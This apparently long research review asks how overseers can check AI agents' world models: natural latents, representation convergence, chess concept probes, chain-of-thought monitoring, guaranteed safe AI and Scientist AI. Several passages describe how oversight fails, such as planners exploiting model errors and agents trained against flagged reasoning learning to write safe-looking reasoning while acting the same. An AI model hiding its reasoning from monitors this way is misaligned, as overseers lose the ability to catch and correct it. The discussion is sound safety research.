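Both corridors have nearly the same structure, so most squares have an obvious counterpart. Oversight is much harder if a human concept corresponds only to a very complicated function of a model's activations. A linear probe will then fail, and we won't know whether the model lacks the information or represents it in a different way. We could train a larger network to do the translation, but this brings back the reporter dilemma. The more complicated the honest translation is, the more likely training is to find one that predicts the labeller's answer instead.

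Goals stated in human concepts need an even more accurate translation into the model's concepts, because an agent looks for the situations that score highest. Suppose a learned translation of "the village is safe" has a 1% chance of misjudging each plan, independently, and gives the plans it misjudges the highest scores. Someone who checks one random plan has a 1% chance of finding an error, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 300 plans has about a 95% chance of choosing a misjudged one. A translation that is accurate enough for answering ordinary questions can therefore still be dangerous as a goal.

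### When concepts must translate

Some researchers expect large mismatches to be rare. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will come to use roughly the same ones. Human language is some evidence for this. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it.

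Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which one mind's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, written Λ. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither observation gives any more information about the other.
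- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature is a natural latent because we can work it out from either part, and once we know it, learning the details of one part doesn't help us predict the other any better.

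Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations and both their latents satisfy mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, both observations contain its information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the observations share, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, or he could use X₂. For Alice to be sure, her latent must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

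The theorem also allows for approximation, which matters because exact natural latents are uncommon. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Neither batch reveals the exact bias, but either one nearly always reveals which side the coin favours. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the two batches favour different sides only about 2% of the time. Anyone whose model explains the connection between the batches must therefore have a latent that nearly determines the favoured side.

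This guarantee is weaker than an overseer would want. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into observations, and many human concepts may not be natural latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. If Bob's latent is the raw data X₁, Alice's concept is a function of it only in the sense that someone could calculate a temperature from a list of particle positions. A probe would then have to compute the concept rather than read it from Bob's latent.

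The approximation is also an average, so it could hide errors in the cases we care about most. Suppose a camera correctly shows whether the diamond is in the vault except one time in a thousand, when a thief has tampered with the camera. The uncertainty left after looking at the camera is about 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. This is a tiny error by the theorem's measure, but the translation could be wrong exactly when there has been a theft.

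Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's research programme in 2023. They found serious gaps in the theory and questioned its relevance to alignment. In particular, the theorems available then did not establish that real minds would learn the abstractions they described. The 2025 theorem deals explicitly with approximation, but the same objection applies because it shows only what follows if Alice's concept is natural, not that people or neural networks tend to learn natural concepts.

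### Do networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that separately trained networks learn similar representations and are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. Part of its evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, the items that one kind of model represents as similar more closely match those that the other does.

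One common way to measure this uses a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's activations and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. Two models can score highly without sharing any activations, because the score depends only on the distances within each model.

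By May 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) described the evidence that representations converge as "overwhelming", but said that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to and that measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this challenge implies that some of the apparent agreement may be accidental, because larger models have more room for chance correlations.

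Comparisons with untrained networks raise a further objection. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using CKA, a standard similarity score. Trained models scored 0.612 on average, while models with random weights scored 0.864. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture. It also found that similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

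The comparison with random networks is an important control, but it doesn't show that the similarity remaining after training comes from architecture. Training could have replaced one kind of similarity with another, just as it replaced Othello-GPT's random activations with a representation of the board. The paper says its results limit the hypothesis but don't refute it.

Most of this research compares how models represent fixed inputs such as pictures and sentences. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied whether models converge on how states change under actions, which is what a transition model represents. A high average score also doesn't guarantee a match on any particular concept, since two models could group thousands of pictures in the same way and still differ on what counts as a stolen diamond. Networks could also share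 concepts that differ from ours, as they would if every network trained on Othello represented the pieces as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white.

Chess allows a more direct comparison with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts.

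Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a different pattern in a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by the fifteenth of 18 layers. Accuracy also fell on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. For knights on strong outposts, one probe's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

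Lomasov and colleagues conclude that playing better makes a network's representations less like human thinking. But they ran no interventions, and a network's late layers prepare its output, so the network may have already used the human concepts in earlier layers and kept only what it needed to choose a move. Their findings do show that a match in one layer need not hold in the next, and that a probe that works on familiar positions may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

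### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If some of a model's concepts are new to us, we might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

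AlphaZero combines a network with a search that explores possible lines of play. The researchers took the line that the search preferred in a position and compared it with a worse line that the search had also considered. They wrote z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for the network's activations at step t of the better and the worse line, and looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, so that most entries would be zero. Such a vector represents something that is more present throughout the better line. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. The method needs no human labels. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they applied it to positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed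 about the best move.

The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Copies trained on a concept's positions improved much more than copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Second, they tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main patterns in the network's activations, using positions from human games and then positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept only the vectors they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

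Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
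| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because with results this mixed across 13 concepts it should be at least 0.3, but even then the gain is unlikely to be pure chance.

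It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group study random AlphaZero puzzles, although they used that control when teaching networks. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to look for stranger moves. The researchers accept this possibility but think it less likely for players who already search for such moves routinely. They call the study a proof of concept.

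In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the Black king's defences, so White can later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better. Each element was familiar, but the combination went against the usual principles. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

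The researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles on this concept had in common. People may therefore be able to learn part of an unfamiliar concept from examples before anyone can put it into words. This is encouraging for oversight, though chess made the task easier. AlphaZero's search supplied an answer to every puzzle, its solutions were not attempts to mislead anyone, and the learners were among the best players in the world. The researchers had also filtered out concepts that another network could not learn, so we can't infer from the results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

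### Concepts without names

A supervised probe could not have found these concepts, because nobody had labels for them. Supervised probes can also miss part of how a familiar network works. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before the layer where probes can first read the whole board correctly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suspect that it uses simpler features, such as whether "mine" discs surround an empty square. Even a perfectly accurate probe for the board cannot confirm this.

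Unsupervised methods look for structure without predefined categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about language by first sorting its examples into several hidden subclasses. The method recovered familiar categories from the language models BERT and ELMo, such as whether a name refers to a person. It also found distinctions missing from the standard human labels, such as one between large and small numbers.

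*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* recounts Collin Burns's argument that label-free methods such as contrast-consistent search, which he proposed, should keep working on systems that surpass people. These methods would remove the need for labels in the vault example, but someone would still have to interpret the results. Farquhar and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong when a label-free probe detected the word "Banana" instead of the truth.

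People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If an unsupervised method found the feature for "the disc on E6 is mine", some of the boards that activated it would have a black disc on E6 and others a white one, so an investigator might dismiss the feature as noise. The pattern would be visible only if each diagram also showed whose turn it was. Even a correct description can make a concept seem more familiar than it is. Schut and colleagues point out that a new concept described in words will resemble existing ideas, because words are tied to those ideas.

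In Othello, we can test a proposed name for a model's concept by intervening on the concept, because the rules determine which moves should become legal after the edit. If a system that surpasses us used an unfamiliar concept, we might not know what change to expect.

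## Overseeing agents with a separate or a buried world model

An overseer who can't tell which concepts a network uses might prefer an agent with an explicit world model, because people could run that model on a plan before the agent acted on it. If a policy had only an implicit model, people would first have to find that model in the weights. A language-model agent falls between the two, because it often writes down what it expects to happen.

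We can compare what each design lets an overseer inspect by following one decision at the dam above the village. This morning the reservoir holds two units of water, and two more will arrive during the day. The village will receive four units if the computer opens the gate today and six if it waits until tomorrow.

### One decision with an explicit model

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the parts that many learned world models share. An encoder compresses the latest observation, such as a camera picture, into a latent state, which is a short list of numbers. A recurrent state carries forward a summary of earlier observations and actions. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and a decoder can turn latent states back into pictures. At the dam, a decision might go like this:

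1. The camera photographs the reservoir, and the encoder turns the picture into a latent state.
2. The dynamics model predicts what would follow "open" and what would follow "closed", then continues from each prediction. Oh calls an imagined sequence of this kind a rollout.
3. Another network estimates how well each rollout would score.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the best rollout.

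An overseer can add a check after each of the first three steps. Decoding the latent state may reveal that the encoder misread the water level. Decoding the rollouts shows what the agent predicts. A person or a program can veto the plan before the gate opens.

Some agents with an explicit world model produce no plan that an overseer could veto. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes agents that use a model to choose actions from agents that use it to learn. MuZero, the game-playing agent that the Sokoban network outperformed, searches through rollouts before each move. The Dreamer agents use rollouts to train a policy, which can then act without searching. An overseer could still run Dreamer's model forward with the policy's choices to forecast where they lead.

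### Why explicit does not mean readable

MuZero's model has no decoder. During training, it starts from a real position, predicts several steps ahead and is penalised for mispredicting the reward, the value (the expected total of future rewards) or the moves that the search would favour. Training never compares the predicted state with the state that actually followed.

The designers intended this. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero with the goal of "value equivalence", meaning that planning in the model should give the same values as planning in the real environment. A model trained separately from the planner can't adapt to what planning needs, and its errors may compound. According to He and colleagues, predicting whole images also uses much of a network's capacity on irrelevant detail.

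Information that doesn't affect the score may matter a great deal to an overseer. Suppose the dam has a second gate, which leads to an empty field, and the score counts only the total amount of water released. A value-equivalent model can treat the two gates as the same gate and still predict every score correctly, so its latent state need not record whether six units of water are heading for the field or for the village. If the latent state doesn't record this, an overseer could not recover it even with a perfect decoder.

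He and colleagues tested how accurate MuZero's model is on the quantities it was trained to predict. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They measured the model's error on a sequence of actions by comparing the total reward it predicted with the total the environment gave. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and it got worse as a policy moved away from the one that had collected the training data. This is a problem for a veto, which matters most when an agent proposes something it has rarely done.

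A planner can also exploit errors in its model, as it can exploit a mistranslated goal, by finding plans that the model overrates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls these plans "false treasures", because the reward exists only in the model. MuZero has some protection against them. Its search repeatedly picks the action a with the largest value of

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N / (1 + N(z, a))

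where Q is the estimated value of the action in latent state z, N(z, a) is how often the search has already tried it, N is the total number of tries and c sets the weight of the second term. The factor π(a | z) is the probability that the learned policy gives to the action. Before the search has tried either of two actions, one that the policy favours at 60% gets a bonus sixty times as large as one at 1%. This keeps the search near familiar actions, where He and colleagues found the model more accurate.

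He and colleagues found that planning still improved MuZero's play, though the separate network that estimates values may account for part of the gain. They speculate that the model mainly gives the agent a more powerful way to represent its policy and values. If they are right, MuZero's model is explicit by design but works more like extra layers of a policy.

The machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun favours another design that predicts in latent space. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) explains the design using V-JEPA, a model trained on video. Training hides blocks of a scene, and the model predicts a list of numbers that summarises the missing blocks, without reconstructing their pixels. It can learn that a ball falls without recording the ball's colour. A later version needed only 62 hours of robot data before a robot arm could use its predictions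 to plan in settings the model had not trained on.

Discarding colour is sensible unless the colour carries information the system needs. If villagers raise a red flag when children are swimming below the dam, a model trained to predict the water may ignore the flag. Tran warns that when a system of this kind fails, investigators have no predicted picture to examine, only the consequences. But she also reports that Nabla, a clinical AI company that works with LeCun's firm AMI Labs, expects an explicit, traceable internal state to give regulators an audit trail. Such a trail could show exactly which numbers the state contained before an accident, but somebody would still have to work out what they meant, as the Othello researchers had to with "mine" and "theirs".

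A decoder that turns latent states into pictures gives overseers limited help. Tran cites a study of video generators that found essentially no correlation between visual realism and physical understanding, so a convincing picture of a calm river is weak evidence that the river will be calm. The planner may also choose its action from the latent states without using the pictures.

### One decision with a buried model

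A policy with no separate world model takes in the camera picture and outputs "open" or "closed". An overseer can see the picture and the action. The network's layers may contain a forecast of tomorrow's release, but the overseer can check it only after someone has found where it is.

Taufeeque and colleagues did this in Sokoban, but they had a small network, a game with known rules and time for a detailed study. Few developers of large systems have all three. Even with these advantages, an overseer might veto a plan that the network's later layers would have discarded anyway, as the chess network Leela discards some winning moves in its later layers.

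The other option is to have a separate model, built by somebody else, predict the effects of a proposed action before the agent carries it out. This method ignores the inside of the policy, so it works for any kind of agent, but its reliability depends on the separate model.

### One decision in written words

A language-model agent might receive the gauge reading as text and write: "The reservoir holds two units. If I wait, tomorrow's release will be six, which could flood the lower houses. I will open the gate today." It then sends a command to the gate. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Its monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from it what the agent is doing and why.

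A person can read the forecast, a program can compare it with a separate model of the dam, and either can hold back a command that contradicts the reasoning. Unlike a probe, the reasoning text doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. The lower houses might appear in it even if no inspector had thought to ask about them.

However, the implicit model produces the text, which may leave out much of what the network has computed, as happened with Claude's silent arithmetic. The network may therefore have represented a danger even if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

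The reasoning may also have little effect on the action. An overseer can test this by editing the reasoning, much as researchers intervened on Othello-GPT's board. They could change "tomorrow's release will be six" to "tomorrow's release will be one" and let the agent continue. If it still opens the gate today, either the forecast played no part in the decision or the agent had another reason, so the overseer should repeat the test with other edits. The text is more likely to matter when a problem takes more steps than the network can complete before it starts to write. Easy decisions, including harmful ones, may leave little trace in the text.

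Overseers can also misread a language model's probabilities, which are for words rather than for the events the words describe. A model may give the sentence "the village floods" a probability of only 2% because it is more likely to write "the lower houses take in water". To estimate the risk of a flood, an overseer would have to add up the probabilities of every way of describing one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore proposes training models to convert sentences into logical statements, whose probabilities refer to the events.

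Training can also make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its decisions. If developers penalise reasoning that looks dangerous, the agent may learn to write reasoning that looks safe while making the same decisions as before, which is similar to what Ngo and colleagues feared for cheating. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids this pressure but doesn't guarantee that the text stays complete.

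### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to meet the kind of standard that regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that testing alone can't provide it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
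- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, because the guarantee concerns its outputs and their effects.

In the dam example, suppose the world model is the two rules for an open and a closed gate, and the specification is that the village never receives more than four units in a day. Starting from an empty reservoir, a verifier that checks all eight three-day plans would reject only "closed, closed, open". It would approve keeping the gate shut for all three days, and its proof would be valid. But that plan leaves six units in the reservoir, so the village would still be in danger, because the next opening would release eight. Adding a rule that no more than two units may remain at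 the end would exclude this plan and "open, closed, closed".

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are much harder to write for AI systems that act in open-ended settings, where "harm" has no agreed definition and a measurable substitute may fail once a system optimises for it.

They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at Level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is at Level 4. Dreamer's model would presumably be at Level 1. MuZero's may not reach that level, since its training doesn't reward it for simulating the world. Their separate scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees begin at Level 8, where a tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

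An imperfect model weakens the guarantee by an amount we can calculate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and one step per day, this is 97% for a month and 69% for a year. The bound ε must also hold for the plans the agent selects, not just for ordinary days at the dam.

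Critics may object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, but a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last reply seems the weakest to me. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports the claim that such a system's behaviour would encode an accurate model, but experts can't audit a model that is buried inside the system they are trying to check.

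People are especially hard to model. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a guardrail must predict social consequences as well as physical ones, and that engineers should build its model from symbolic software. He compares a neural network to a calculator that looks up its answers in an enormous unstructured table. If the calculator passes 120 tests, we know only that it works for those 120 sums. The comparison does not fit every network, because researchers correctly predicted Othello-GPT's moves on boards that no game can reach. It fits the largest systems better, because nobody understands them in such detail.

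Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a whole set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier could require safety under all of them. At the dam, the set might include somebody wading in the river whenever the gate opens. No release would then pass the check, but never opening the gate isn't safe either. Removing the wader from the set means making an assumption about people that the proof can't check.

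The nearer-term proposals avoid much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues describe DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also describe self-driving cars with monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road and switch to a backup system if they don't.

### Scientist AI

Guaranteed safe AI needs a trustworthy world model for domains where nobody can write one by hand. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a source for it with other colleagues. Their "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes, has two components. A world model generates theories that explain the available data as chains of cause and effect, and gives each theory a weight:

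P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

Here P(theory) halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. A neural network, called the inference machine, then answers questions by approximately averaging over the theories. Neither component has a goal or keeps memory between questions.

The averaging makes the system cautious. Suppose the theory that the river channel is clear has a weight of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance that a planned release will flood houses. The theory that silt blocks the channel has a weight of 10% and implies a 30% chance. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the release, while a system that relied only on the most probable theory would allow it. The guardrail likewise considers several plausible meanings of the safety rule, estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action violates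 at least one, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

Separating the theories from the inference might also make the model easier to read. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. If the world is similar, people could audit the short theories even if the inference machine remained opaque. The theories would also represent "someone wrote that the channel is clear" separately from "the channel is clear", with the second as only one possible cause of the first. This is meant to avoid the failure in which CCS learned Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

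Most of this is still a plan. Researchers have used the proposed training methods only on narrow subjects, where the theories are short enough that networks much smaller than today's leading systems can generate them. The averaging also covers only the theories the system has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding every mountain in the world blind, with only an altimeter. If the system never found the silt theory, the estimated risk would be 0.1% and the guardrail would approve the release.

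Questions about impossible situations pose a further problem. Training would not penalise any answer to them, because the probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) / P(X), which has no value when P(X) is zero. The proposed remedy is to refuse questions whose premise is extremely improbable. This might also block an agent's good but very unusual plans.

The proposal also assumes that the system will not acquire goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without, and ten extra bits would cut its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. That reasoning applies more clearly to the theories than to the inference machine, where the question is still whether a predictor can become a planner, as discussed above. Even a predictor without goals could choose between forecasts that would each come true if people believed them, so the designers would ask the predictor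 what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Bengio and colleagues also require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so guarding a very capable agent would first require building a very capable predictor.

### Testing the model itself

Both proposals depend on knowing how good a world model is. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Some benchmarks measure how good generated video looks, and newer ones test physical common sense or how useful a model is for training robots. A model can score well and still reason poorly about physics or fail when conditions change.

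The brief describes a car that trains in a learned model. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, the car may learn to drive too fast, and it will still pass if engineers test it in the same model. An overseer who uses an agent's own world model to decide which of its plans to veto would repeat this mistake, because the error that made a plan attractive to the agent would also make it look safe to the overseer.

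Independent models may be hard to get. Zhang and colleagues note that the most useful simulator for a self-driving shuttle is often the manufacturer's own, so a public agency may be unable to tell a robust vehicle from one that does well under conditions the manufacturer chose. They recommend continued field testing and a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took. For MuZero or V-JEPA, the inferred state would be an unlabelled list of numbers. The institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and one of the brief's authors runs a world-model company, but the finding about benchmarks does not favour the industry.

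### What each design offers

| Design | What an overseer can inspect before the action | How the check can fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model that predicts observations (Dreamer) | Pictures of predicted futures | The pictures look right but the physics is wrong | Capacity spent on irrelevant detail |
| Explicit model in latent space (MuZero, V-JEPA) | Unlabelled states, and sometimes predicted scores | The model has discarded what the overseer needs | Little for the agent, since the design favours performance |
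| Policy with a buried model | The proposed action, and any activations that researchers have decoded | The decoded plan isn't the one the network follows | Little for the agent, a great deal of research |
| Language-model agent | Written forecasts and reasons | The text omits something or has no effect | Slower decisions, and limits on how developers train the text |
| Any agent with a separate, audited model | A verdict on the action | The model or the specification has a gap | Good actions blocked, and little use where people can't build a model |

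Only the last design can support a proof about an action's effects, and at present only for narrow systems whose surroundings people can describe. An explicit model learned by the agent makes its predictions easier to locate, which helps with research and accident investigations, but people may not be able to read them. Written reasoning is probably the most informative check on today's language-model agents, and the easiest to lose through training.

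Overseers can combine these checks. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together once in n² cases. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of dangerous plans would together miss one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same flawed simulator, they may miss the same plans, and together they could miss as many as one in 100.

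## What world-model quality says about future capabilities

Building checks like these takes time, so developers need some idea of which dangerous abilities the next AI systems will have. One way to forecast this is to look at the quality of a system's world model. A network with a coherent model of a domain should be able to work out answers to tasks it has never seen, while one that relies on a collection of separate rules should fail when conditions change, because none of its rules covers the new case.

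Suppose two networks learn to predict the dam's releases from a log in which the gate never stays shut for more than three days. The first may learn the two rules for a closed and an open gate, and so be able to work out that thirty closed days followed by an open one would send 62 units into the village. The second may learn only that the release is two, four, six or eight units depending on the last few entries, which doesn't let it predict the release after thirty closed days. Both would do equally well on entries like those in the log, but the first would already have the knowledge a saboteur needs, even though nobody trained it to plan a flood.

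If most large networks are like the first one, dangerous abilities could appear without any training aimed at them, and removing dangerous examples from the training data would not prevent this. If most are like the second, each ability would need its own examples, and developers would have more warning.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether accurate prediction leads to a model that carries over to new tasks. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The researchers asked whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler has also found something like Newton's law.

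Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its R², a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

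The researchers then examined the network's inductive bias, meaning how it generalizes from a few examples of a new task. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of a planet's true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. If the network reasoned from the state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

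In a second test, the fine-tuned network had to predict the force on a planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. It predicted the forces badly. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, produced five different formulas from the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple predictor with access to the true state.

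Symbolic regression will fit some strange formula to any sufficiently bad predictions, so the five formulas show that the network's predictions were bad, not that it contains five laws of gravity. The force test also requires information that the training data barely contain, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

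A smaller version of the experiment tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems and models that are now old.

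### Boards that look the same to a network

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on Othello games. The transformer's most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time. To test its inductive bias, they randomly assigned each board a 0 or a 1 and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples. They then checked whether move sequences that lead to the same board got the same answer, and whether sequences that lead to different boards usually got different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84.

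The trained network was more likely to confuse two boards when they allowed the same legal moves. It had learned from predicting moves to keep the distinctions that matter for legality, but it blurred some of the others. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that probes can read Othello-GPT's board, because a network may store the board without relying on it when it learns something new.

The second measure, however, penalizes a network for giving the same answer for two boards that differ by one disc, although treating similar boards alike is sensible on most tasks. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three more natural questions about the board, and learning to predict moves helped a great deal on these.

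| Question about the board | Transformer started from random weights | Transformer that had learned to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

A network with a poor score for inductive bias can still transfer well to new tasks. The paper reports that networks with better scores transferred better, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for accuracy on the three questions, but it omits the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores, using the paper's definition of the combined score, gives the same sizes with a minus sign. Much of this negative correlation comes from one network with random starting weights, which scored far higher than all the others and was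 among the least accurate. These data therefore do not support using the score to predict which networks will transfer well.

### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to choices its designers made. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a random starting representation, so the network began with no information about the distances between bins. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were close together. When they plotted a circular orbit from the network's representations, they got a fuzzy cloud of points. Because the network represents distances poorly, it will have trouble learning a law that depends on distance.

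They trained smaller networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some random noise so that the networks learned to recover from their own errors. These networks predicted orbits better than the ones with bins, but their internal model depended on how many past positions they could see. Newton's law needs only the last two, because the next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ(Δt)²

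where aᵢ is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position and Δt is the time between positions. When a network could see only two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could see 100, they recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). With two positions, the figure for the ellipse was about 0.9.

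A network that fits ellipses has a coherent model, but not Newton's. It is closer to the orrery than to the simulator on Andreas's scale. The ellipse networks also predicted more accurately, because a fit to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. A forecaster who ranked the networks by prediction accuracy would therefore have wrongly favored the ones whose model applies to fewer problems.

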